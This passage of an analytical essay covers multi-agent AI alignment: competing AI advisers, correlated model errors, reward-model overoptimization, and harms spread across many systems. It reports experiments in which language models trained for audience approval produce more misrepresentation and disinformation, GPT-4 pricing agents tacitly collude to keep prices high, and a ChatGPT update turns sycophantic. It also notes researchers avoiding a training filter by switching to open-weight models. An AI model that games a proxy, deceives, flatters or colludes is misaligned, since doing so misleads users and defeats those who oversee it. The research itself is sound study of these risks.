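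The proof also covers only a provider changing its rule alone, not providers that collude. Collusion would be harmless if the three drug companies shared all their gains and losses equally, because they would then jointly want exactly what the doctor wants. But their stakes may differ. Compared with honest advice, prescribing drug A to everyone raises company A's utility by 0.17 and lowers each rival's by 0.28. If a unit of utility is worth four times as much money to company A as to the others, it can pay both of them to keep quiet and still gain. Companies might also use another market where they compete to punish a rival for giving honest advice.

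Alice must also know how each system behaves, draw the right conclusions from its messages, and act on them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally implausible, and that the providers must reach an equilibrium that is hard to find even in simpler games. They add that the commitment assumption fits today's models, whose weights stay fixed after training, better than it would fit systems that keep adapting during conversations.

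The proof also assumes that Alice judges outcomes by her real values. If she chooses by a proxy, the proof still works with the proxy in place of u. Competition then gives her nearly the highest proxy score her advisers could help her reach, which is when overoptimization does harm.

The providers also have to know about each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' utilities add up to hers. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. Defendants described as innocent are then equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the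 judge acquits when the chances are even. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. She would have got 2 if each lawyer had taken the other into account.

Market alignment itself may fail. Suppose all the drug companies sell the same painkiller, and each company's system prefers that the doctor prescribe it whether or not the patient needs it. If most patients who complain of pain do need it, the doctor will prescribe it to all of them unless some system tells her which ones don't, and no system gains by telling her. Because the systems share this error, adding a fourth company with the same interest would not help.

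Opposed commercial interests are one reason why errors might cancel. Another is chance. Suppose every developer aims at Alice's true utility and misses at random, with independent errors that average zero in every situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the simple average of k systems is within ε of her utility everywhere if

k > ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²),

where N is the number of combinations of action and state. For N = 100,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 3,400 systems. Making N a million times larger raises the number only to about 6,100, but halving ε quadruples it. Fewer systems may be enough if the weights can vary, and Collina and colleagues also test market alignment on data from language models. Still, thousands of independent attempts is a lot to ask of an industry with a handful of leading developers, and copies of one model don't count as separate attempts.

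Competitors also may not stay different. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes work by Raghavan, who found that competition among generative AI systems tends to make their content more alike, although stronger competition can counteract this.

Finally, real providers serve many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) finds that the outcome for users then depends on whether each provider can offer them different models. If it can, and a version of market alignment holds for every user separately, each user does nearly as well as she would with her own perfectly aligned system limited to the evidence that the relevant providers have in common. If each provider must offer a single public model, the same condition can almost completely fail to secure this result.

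For example, suppose there are two users and two providers. Each provider puts a weight of 1/3 on one user learning the truth and 2/3 on the other staying ignorant, and the two providers favour different users. Each user gets a payoff of 1 by acting on the truth and 0.05 by doing nothing. If a provider uses a public model to tell the truth, both users learn it and the provider gets 1/3, but it gets 2/3 if it stays silent. Both providers can therefore stay silent in equilibrium, leaving each user with 0.05. With personalized models, each provider would inform the user it favours, and both users would get 1.

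Public models can also let a new user harm the existing ones. In another example, a provider tells its only user the truth until a second user arrives, whom it would rather keep ignorant. It then tells neither of them the truth, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. Personalized models prevent this, but they presumably also give a provider detailed information about each user's mistakes, which matters if users don't respond as perfectly as the theorem assumes.

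### Systems that act on the world directly

When AI systems act for themselves, nobody chooses among their proposals, so the outcome depends on how their separate effects combine. Suppose the value of the world is the cube root of xyz, where x, y and z are the amounts of three goods. Each unit costs 1 and the total budget is 1. The best plan is to make a third of a unit of each good, which gives a value of 1/3.

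An agent that ignores z and cares equally about the other two goods spends half the budget on x and half on y. Since z is 0, the value is 0. If three agents split the budget equally and each ignores a different good, each agent makes 1/6 of a unit of each good it cares about. Two agents make each good, so the totals are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which is the best plan, although none of the agents knew about it or wanted it.

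This works only if people can combine what the agents make. If each agent runs its own region, and a region has value only if it contains all three goods, every region has a value of 0.

| Who spends the budget | Value if outputs pool | Value if each region needs all three goods |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 | 0 |
| Three agents that ignore different goods | 1/3 | 0 |
| Three agents that ignore the same good | 0 | 0 |

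Books and medicines pool fairly well because people can make them in one place and use them in another, but clean air, quiet and physical safety have to exist where people live. Carlsmith's universe of separate domains belongs in the right-hand column, where having many agents doesn't help, whereas it can help a great deal in the left-hand column, provided the agents don't all leave out the same thing.

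Pooling can work even when the agents have unequal power. If one agent has 80 percent of the budget and the other two have 10 percent each, the result has 82 percent of the best possible value, or 95 percent if the agents can see what the others are making. In that case, both weaker agents spend everything on the good that the strong one ignores, because they value it and it is scarce. These figures depend on the cube root, which makes even a small amount of a missing good very valuable. If people needed a large minimum of each good, a weak minority of agents would help less.

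The 1,000-state world from the models of a single optimizer gives a similar result. There, every agent overrated the same bad state, and eight agents that each had power k = 10 and their own region achieved a human value of 0.78 per region. If they instead act in turn on one region, each starts from the probabilities that the last one left. The Boltzmann formula then multiplies the probability of each state by exp(10g) eight times, which is the same as multiplying it once by exp(80g). The eight agents together have the same effect as one agent with k = 80, and human value falls to 0.004. Limiting each agent's power therefore does not protect human value if all of them push the same part of the world in the same wrong direction.

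If each of the eight agents overrates a different bad state, the other seven push against it, and human value reaches 0.89, as high as with a correct goal. If seven of the eight share the same error, the chance of the bad state is about 1 percent, compared with 99.5 percent when all eight share it. The one dissenter lowers that state's average rating to 0.875, just below the 0.9 that all eight give to the best ordinary state. But if nineteen agents out of twenty shared the error, the average rating would be 0.95, and with enough combined power the bad state would again be the likely outcome.

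In this model, several equally powerful agents acting on one world behave like a single agent with their average goal and combined power. This helps when their errors differ, but a shared error is as dangerous as it would be in a single dominant system. The model assumes that every agent can reverse what the others have done. If one agent reached its preferred state first and made it irreversible, the process would end there, whatever the average goal was.

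### Harms too small to notice

Agents with different goals may still reduce the same common good as a side effect. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems each reduce people's trust in what they read, for example, by 0.1 percent of what is left. The fraction remaining is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each system were instead equally likely to raise or lower trust by 0.1 percent, independently of the others, trust would typically end up only about 3 percent above or below where it started.

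The difference arises because the total of harms in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of systems, while the total of independent errors of random sign grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 systems, the shared harm would leave about 0.005 percent of the good, while the random errors would typically change it by about 10 percent.

A slight tilt is enough to produce serious losses. If 550 of the 1,000 systems lower the good and 450 raise it, about 90 percent remains, a loss three times the typical random deviation. Correlation matters as much. If each system's error has size d and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical deviation is roughly

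d·√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If d is 0.1 percent and n is 1,000, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 increases the typical deviation from 3 percent to about 32 percent, even though each system is as accurate as before.

How much these losses matter depends on what else people have. In the three-good example, cutting one good to 37 percent of its best level reduces value to only about 72 percent. If all three goods fall to 37 percent, value also falls to 37 percent. The calculation assumes that each system takes a share of what remains. If each took 0.1 percent of the original amount, nothing would be left.

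Checks on individual systems would miss this kind of harm. A regulator who banned any product that reduced trust by more than 1 percent would approve all 1,000, and a court that asked whether any single product had caused noticeable damage would find that none had. Withdrawing one product would restore almost no trust. Rivals would have no particular reason to object to each other's contributions, since each loses so little from them. A limit on the total loss of trust could work, but somebody would have to measure it and decide which systems must cut back.

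The damage can be sudden. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a model in which each agent i raises its own variable, xᵢ, and can't see the others. Let X be the sum of these variables and T a threshold. Every agent's true goal is worth a + X while X is at most T, but a − X once X exceeds T. Suppose T is 100 and there are ten agents. If each sets its variable at 9, the true goal is worth a + 90. If each moves to 11, the true goal is worth a − 110, although every agent sees its own measure, xᵢ, rise. If only one agent had moved to 11, X would have been 92, still below the threshold.

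Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in several regions that each see only their local catch, until the whole fish population collapses. He calls the general problem accidental steering, in which agents together push a system into conditions that at least one of them did not foresee, causing an overoptimization which that agent would not have caused alone. Even simple agents can do this. He cites two pricing programs on Amazon whose interaction drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

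*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model with a different kind of jump. Its AI agents put some weight on passing evaluations and can divert computing power from useful work. When the weight is small enough, they divert none, so a flawed goal has no effect on their behaviour. At somewhat higher weights, agents with the same goals may divert either a little or a great deal, depending partly on how much they expect the others to divert. Above a weight of about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains. The exact figure is specific to a deliberately simple model, but the result suggests that a market could restrain flawed systems for a long time and then stop doing so after a small change in their goals, or even their expectations.

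### Waste, deception and control

Manheim lists four other ways interacting optimizers go wrong. One is coordination failure, when agents with compatible goals interfere with each other. In his example, agents split their funds between bidding for a fixed resource and using it. Each gets a share of the resource in proportion to its bid.

In a simple version of this contest, each agent maximizes its own output, which is its share of the resource multiplied by the funds it has left. In equilibrium, two agents each spend a third of their funds on bidding, and ten agents each spend about 47 percent. Because their bids are equal, they get the same shares as if all had bid almost nothing. Ten agents therefore lose nearly half of what they could have produced, and nobody gains from the loss. Manheim notes that uncoordinated agents can overspend in this way even if they all have the same goal.

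The other three involve one agent exploiting another. In adversarial optimization, an opponent learns how its victim measures success and then steers it towards cases where the measure is wrong. Manheim's example is Enron, which could plan the maintenance of power lines and plants to influence an electricity market that set prices by a known formula. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent gives the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence, as traders do when they use private exchanges to conceal their transactions. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer the victim runs on, or something else the victim relies on, and directly changes the victim's goal, data or output.

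These attacks threaten the guarantee that protects Alice. Her advisers may withhold evidence, but she knows their conversation rules and can work out what their silence means. The opponents in Manheim's attacks succeed because the victim doesn't fully understand them. Manheim argues that no agent can avoid this entirely, since it has to simplify a world that contains other agents at least as complicated as itself. If AI providers understand users much better than users understand them, competition may reward the provider that is best at finding users' mistakes.

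Limiting how hard each system optimizes helps with only some of these problems. Manheim thinks that quantilizers, which did well in the 1,000-state example, could stop a system from exploiting others or overoptimizing by accident. But they would not defend it against an exploitative rival or prevent failures that arise from the interaction of many systems, such as a thousand cautious systems each taking their 0.1 percent.

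Manheim supports his list with small models and real cases, but he doesn't estimate how often such failures occur. In 2018 he described the failures seen so far as minimally disruptive and expected them to grow worse as more capable systems spread. His definition is also narrower than the concern about human values. He counts something as a multi-agent failure only if the actions of others lead an agent to harm its own outcome. This excludes a case where AI systems coordinate perfectly and all get what they want in a world that has no place for people.

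## Experiments with language models under competition

The mathematical models show what would happen if many AI systems erred in different ways, erred in the same way, or colluded, but they do not show which of these things real systems do. Researchers have begun to test this with language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. The experiments are small, and in many of them one language model simulates the people another is supposed to serve.

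### One model and a learned proxy

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a reward model, which scores its answers. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) replaced them, and its scores counted as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones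 in two ways. Best-of-n has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to score higher.

With both methods, true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the divergence between the optimized model's behaviour and its original behaviour. True reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed these formulas, in which α and β depend on the reward model and its data:

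- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Both curves are flat near the top, so a developer who slightly overshot the best stopping point would lose little. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

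Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize sooner than one with 1.2 billion, since both peaked at almost the same divergence. Within this narrow range of sizes, the damage depended on how far optimization went and hardly at all on the size of the language model.

Gao and colleagues infer from the fall in true reward that the proxies' errors were not simply independent and light-tailed. If they had been, more optimization would have kept raising true reward.

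*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as they had predicted from theory. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, barely more than a plain logarithm (99.0 percent), while growth in proportion to the data explained only 57 percent. They found the same slow growth when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

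All three studies used an AI system to supply the "true" judgment, so they measure how far one learned judge differs from another. If both judges made the same mistake about what people value, the results would not show it.

### Training models to please an audience

Whether people buy a firm's product is a cruder proxy than a reward model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models that learn from this kind of success. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and gave them three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

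The audience was a third language model, GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 characters, including some from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two texts. Each character commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it on the text most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains it to predict the audience's comments.

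Afterwards, another model, GPT-4o, checked new texts for harmful content. It flagged these percentages:

| | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection | Llama, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
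| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Some of the relative increases were large but started from small counts. With text feedback, Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell by 29 percent under the same training. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, from about 9 pitches to about 15.

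El and Zou call this exchange of honesty for success "Moloch's Bargain", but success and dishonesty did not always increase together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's pitches won 50.08 percent of contests against those of the untrained model, practically no gain, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The paper's headline figures for elections also pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

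The labels cover more than their names suggest. The disinformation test flags any text that introduces a number the source doesn't contain, whether or not the number is true. It rightly flagged a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct date that the model knew. El and Zou compared the flags with human judgments and found good agreement for most tests, but they used only 20 texts per test. Twenty texts are too few to reveal an error rate of one or two percent, and several rates in the table are no higher than that.

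El and Zou also checked whether success with the simulated audience carried over to people. Paid participants compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 judgments (56.2 percent), compared with 55.9 percent for the simulated audience. El and Zou's significance test treats the judgments as independent, although they come from 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is less certain than the test indicates. The comparison also covers only one model and one task.

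El and Zou don't draw the more hopeful implication of this human result, which is that a rule against false claims might cost sellers very little. The trained Llama misrepresented the product in only 2.6 percent of its pitches, and the untrained one in 2.3 percent. Unless the checker missed a great deal, misleading pitches can account for only a small part of the six-point gain, and most of it must come from better writing or something else that the tests did not flag.

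The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 percent. Social media disinformation rose by 9 percent on average, though it fell in most of the individual results.

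The simulated customers choose only once. They never return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, leave a bad review, sue the seller or check a speech against the record. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated claims. The experiment therefore shows the effect of competitive pressure without reputation, liability or fact-checking, but not how much of the harm these would prevent.

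Both texts in each contest came from the same model, so the training didn't involve a rival firm either, and a monopolist who wanted more attention could train a model in the same way. Competition matters because it gives every firm a reason to do so, and each training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor. Two models from different developers, trained to please the same audience, also changed in the same direction on four of the five measures. Pursuing the same customers could therefore lead different models to make the same errors.

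### Whether a mix of models fits people better than one

The theorem that competing advisers can serve a user well assumes that some weighted average of their goals is close to hers. Collina and colleagues tested whether such an average exists. In their first test, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection under instructions to judge as an ordinary person with common sense, and those scores stood in for the user. They then had another model rephrase the instructions in 100 ways, and each version produced a slightly different adviser.

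They chose the weights that best matched the user's scores on four fifths of the scenarios and tested them on the rest, rotating which fifth they held back. With all 100 advisers, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single adviser. In a second test, which used the average ratings that real people gave to films in the MovieLens collection, the reduction was about 71 percent, or about 75 percent when the weights didn't have to sum to one.

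A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion polls from people and from nine language models. For individual respondents, the best weighted combination of models (again with weights that didn't have to sum to one) consistently matched the person's answers more closely than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the fit. This was the most realistic of the tests because it used different models rather than variations on one prompt, and the targets were the opinions of particular people.

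These results support the idea that a mix can be better than any of its parts, but they don't show that the error is small in every situation, as the main theorem requires. A mean squared error can be small while a few errors are very large, and an error cut in half can still be large. In the ETHICS test, the user and all the advisers are the same underlying model, GPT-4.1-mini. If that model's view of morality is mistaken, the test still counts it as correct.

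Another difficulty is that Collina and colleagues could find the weights only because they already had the user's answers. The theorem relies on competition among advisers, so nobody needs to know the weights, but anyone building a better adviser by combining existing ones would need reliable human judgments to fit them. A simple average needs no such data, but it did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser.

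The simple average did worse than one of its own members, which suggests that most of the advisers were wrong in the same direction, and this would keep their errors from cancelling. If the 100 advisers had made independent errors of equal size that averaged zero, the simple average would have had a hundredth of the mean squared error of a typical adviser. The fitted weights succeeded by relying on a minority of the advisers, about 26 of the 100 for films and 18 for ethics. Collina and colleagues also tried more varied advisers, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres, with similar results.

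They then simulated the version of the game in which the user tests every adviser and picks one. The simulations had up to six advisers and between three and nine possible actions. Each adviser chose a rule for which action to recommend in each state of the world, instead of holding a conversation. Each began with the rule that would suit it best if it had no competitors, and the user picked the adviser whose rule served her best. The others then took turns offering new rules. An offer succeeded only if it was better for both the adviser making it and the user, and the process stopped when no adviser could make such an offer.

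The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. This was bound to happen because the simulation satisfies the theorem's assumptions, including that the user knows exactly what each rule is worth to her. The new findings are that she usually did better than the guaranteed minimum, often much better, and that going from one adviser to two brought a large improvement in most cases. This is encouraging for industries with few firms, because a few competitors may be enough.

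### How often different models make the same mistake

Rephrased prompts for one model are a weak test of independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models from many developers. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and included only cases where both models in a pair were wrong, so that two accurate models wouldn't seem alike just because both knew the answer.

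Kim and colleagues found that when two models in a set of 71 both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. In another set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

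More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that concurrent work by Goel and others reached the same conclusion with a different measure. If the pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but other models will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Some of this agreement has harmless causes. A wrong answer may be tempting to anyone, so models can agree more often than they would by choosing at random, and the answer key may itself be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong". All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. In cases like these, the models agreed because the test was flawed.

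A newer result suggests that shared mistakes remain common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right only 70 percent of the time but erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 95 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 tested models had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14 percent of them.

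Kim and colleagues also measured correlated errors in judgments on a scale, which are closer to the weighted averages in the theorem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The formula for correlated harms to public trust also gives the error of an average, once the total is divided by the number of models. If every pair of models had a correlation of 0.65 and their errors varied equally, averaging 20 models would remove only 18 percent of the typical error, and averaging an unlimited number would remove 19 percent. If the errors were independent, averaging 20 models would remove 78 percent. The true correlation may be lower than 0.65, because both models in a pair are compared with the same human rating,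 and any quirk in that rating counts as an error they share.

The same data show how shared errors hurt people who depend on having several chances. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every employer should have rejected, but having 20 employers protected applicants far less than it would have if the rankings had been independent.

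Employers hired the best candidates when they all used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. An employer choosing a model for its accuracy would therefore help make mistakes more uniform across the market. However, in a simulation where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

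All these tests concern facts or narrow professional judgments, so they are indirect evidence about mistakes about human values. They are still evidence against assuming that systems from different companies make mistakes independently.

### Rivals that stop competing

Different errors among AI systems would not protect users if the systems' owners stopped competing for those users. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests whether AI systems compete on price. Two firms sell similar products, and each leaves its pricing to a separate copy of GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, each copy sets a price, then learns both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The copies can communicate only through their prices. They are instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding a price war.

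Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the firm should focus on long-run profit, and profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. Another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern in auctions, when the firms used different pricing agents, and, in the 2026 version of their paper, with the much newer GPT-5.2.

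*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Under the first instructions, 76 percent of runs ended with prices above the competitive level, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second instructions, 29 percent of runs ended above the competitive level, and the average price was below it. The tendency to collude evidently varies between models.

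The market's demand formula, which Garra sets out, shows why high prices can last. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

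A firm that undercuts its rival gains 7.5 in that round. If the rival responds by permanently returning to the competitive price, the firm loses 11.4 in every later round, so a single round of retaliation more than cancels the gain. The monopoly price harms customers, 27 percent of whom buy nothing, compared with 6 percent at the competitive price.

The agents' written plans fit this explanation. GPT-4 wrote down its reasoning and carried its plans from round to round, and it wrote more about avoiding price wars under the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with text expressing concern about price wars, and ran them again from there. Prices were substantially higher than before. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did and to raise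 them again only gradually.

Rivals can avoid competing on things other than price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models decided how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them.

The incentives in the pricing experiments could also affect the competing advisers in Collina and colleagues' theorem, which treats the decision to advise honestly as a single choice. If the advisers' owners compete month after month, each might hold back from honest advice because it expects the others to retaliate. The experiments don't involve advice, so they don't test this directly, but they show that language models can sustain this kind of restraint without any agreement.

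### Which checks worked

Garra tested three remedies for high prices. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from a firm's profit brought prices close to that level and removed the price difference between the two sets of instructions. This remedy followed an economic theory in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's eventual price, whereas fixed fines do not. Adding a third seller worked best, pushing prices below the level that theory predicted for a market with three sellers.

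Garra calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model in one artificial market. It still modestly supports Hanson's preference for law over values, because changing what the agents gained from high prices had more effect than telling them to behave well. El and Zou's instructions to stay faithful to the facts also did not prevent the increase in misleading text. A real court would have a harder task than Garra's simulated one, because it would have to estimate what the price would have been under competition.

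When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system flagged the job as unsafe and rejected it, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. They could still do the research with Qwen and Llama, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and train on their own computers. A company's restrictions on training its own models therefore don't stop people who can get a model elsewhere.

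Kim and colleagues had language models mark other models' answers. They found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. A weaker system supervising a stronger one would therefore sometimes penalize it for correct answers.

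The experiments thus favour checks that change what a system's owner gains or let a new competitor in, at least where someone can measure the harm independently, as with an overcharge or a false product claim. They give much less reason to hope that several language models will correct one another's mistakes. Even in Collina and colleagues' tests, where combining models worked best, someone had to supply human judgments to show which models to trust.

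## What deployed systems show about checks and shared proxies

Deployed systems have real customers and owners with money at stake, and in 2026 a few of them harmed outsiders, but researchers can't vary one factor while holding the rest fixed, as they can in experiments. Social media is the best place to start because its ranking programs optimize a measurable proxy for what people want, and several large companies compete for the same users.

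### A proxy that rival platforms share

ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that social media companies get most of their revenue from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer and see more ads. Their ranking programs therefore predict engagement, meaning which posts a user will click on, reply to or spend time on. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

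*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) tested how well engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Because the chronological set reflects whom people choose to follow, any difference between the sets comes from the algorithm.

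The table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary within the chronological set.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected political tweets that were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, but readers were only slightly less satisfied with them. If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a chronological one about 70 percent of the time, and the reader would want it less about 55 percent of the time. The algorithm also favoured tweets that were partisan or hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and people thought worse of those opponents after reading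 the tweets it chose (by 0.17 standard deviations).

Engagement was a passable proxy across all tweets, since people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. Among political tweets, however, the algorithm favored those people liked less. Someone who checked only average satisfaction would have concluded that the algorithm was working well. Jenner and Treutlein describe the same danger in a learned goal that is right in most situations and wrong in a few.

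The researchers had predicted that the algorithm would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. But readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey.

Milli and colleagues also tried replacing the proxy with what people said they wanted to see. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want is therefore a proxy too, and a platform that optimized hard for it might show people little except views they agree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility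 fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise.

The audit covers one platform for about two weeks, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It can't show that TikTok or Facebook makes the same mistake about politics, or that any harm lasts. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over up to three months, but it could not measure how algorithms change what people write.

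Still, the audit helps explain why competition between platforms might not correct such an error. Twitter's users could already switch to the chronological timeline, but the company's internal tests found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. A rival that gave people what they said they wanted would gain only if they also spent more time there. As long as advertisers pay for attention, a user who leaves one platform in frustration will probably find another that also ranks by engagement. Simulated audiences created a similar pressure in El and Zou's experiments, but here it comes from how the whole industry makes money.

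### A flattering model and its withdrawal

A company that controls its product can correct a flawed proxy quickly once it decides to. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model update's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its chat models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

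Giving user ratings more weight can make a model flatter users, even if neither the ratings nor the main signal becomes less accurate. Suppose a flattering reply scores 3 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 4 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have 20 percent of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores 1.6 points lower overall. At 50 percent, it scores half a point higher. The model's behaviour changes when the weight on user ratings passes about 43 percent.

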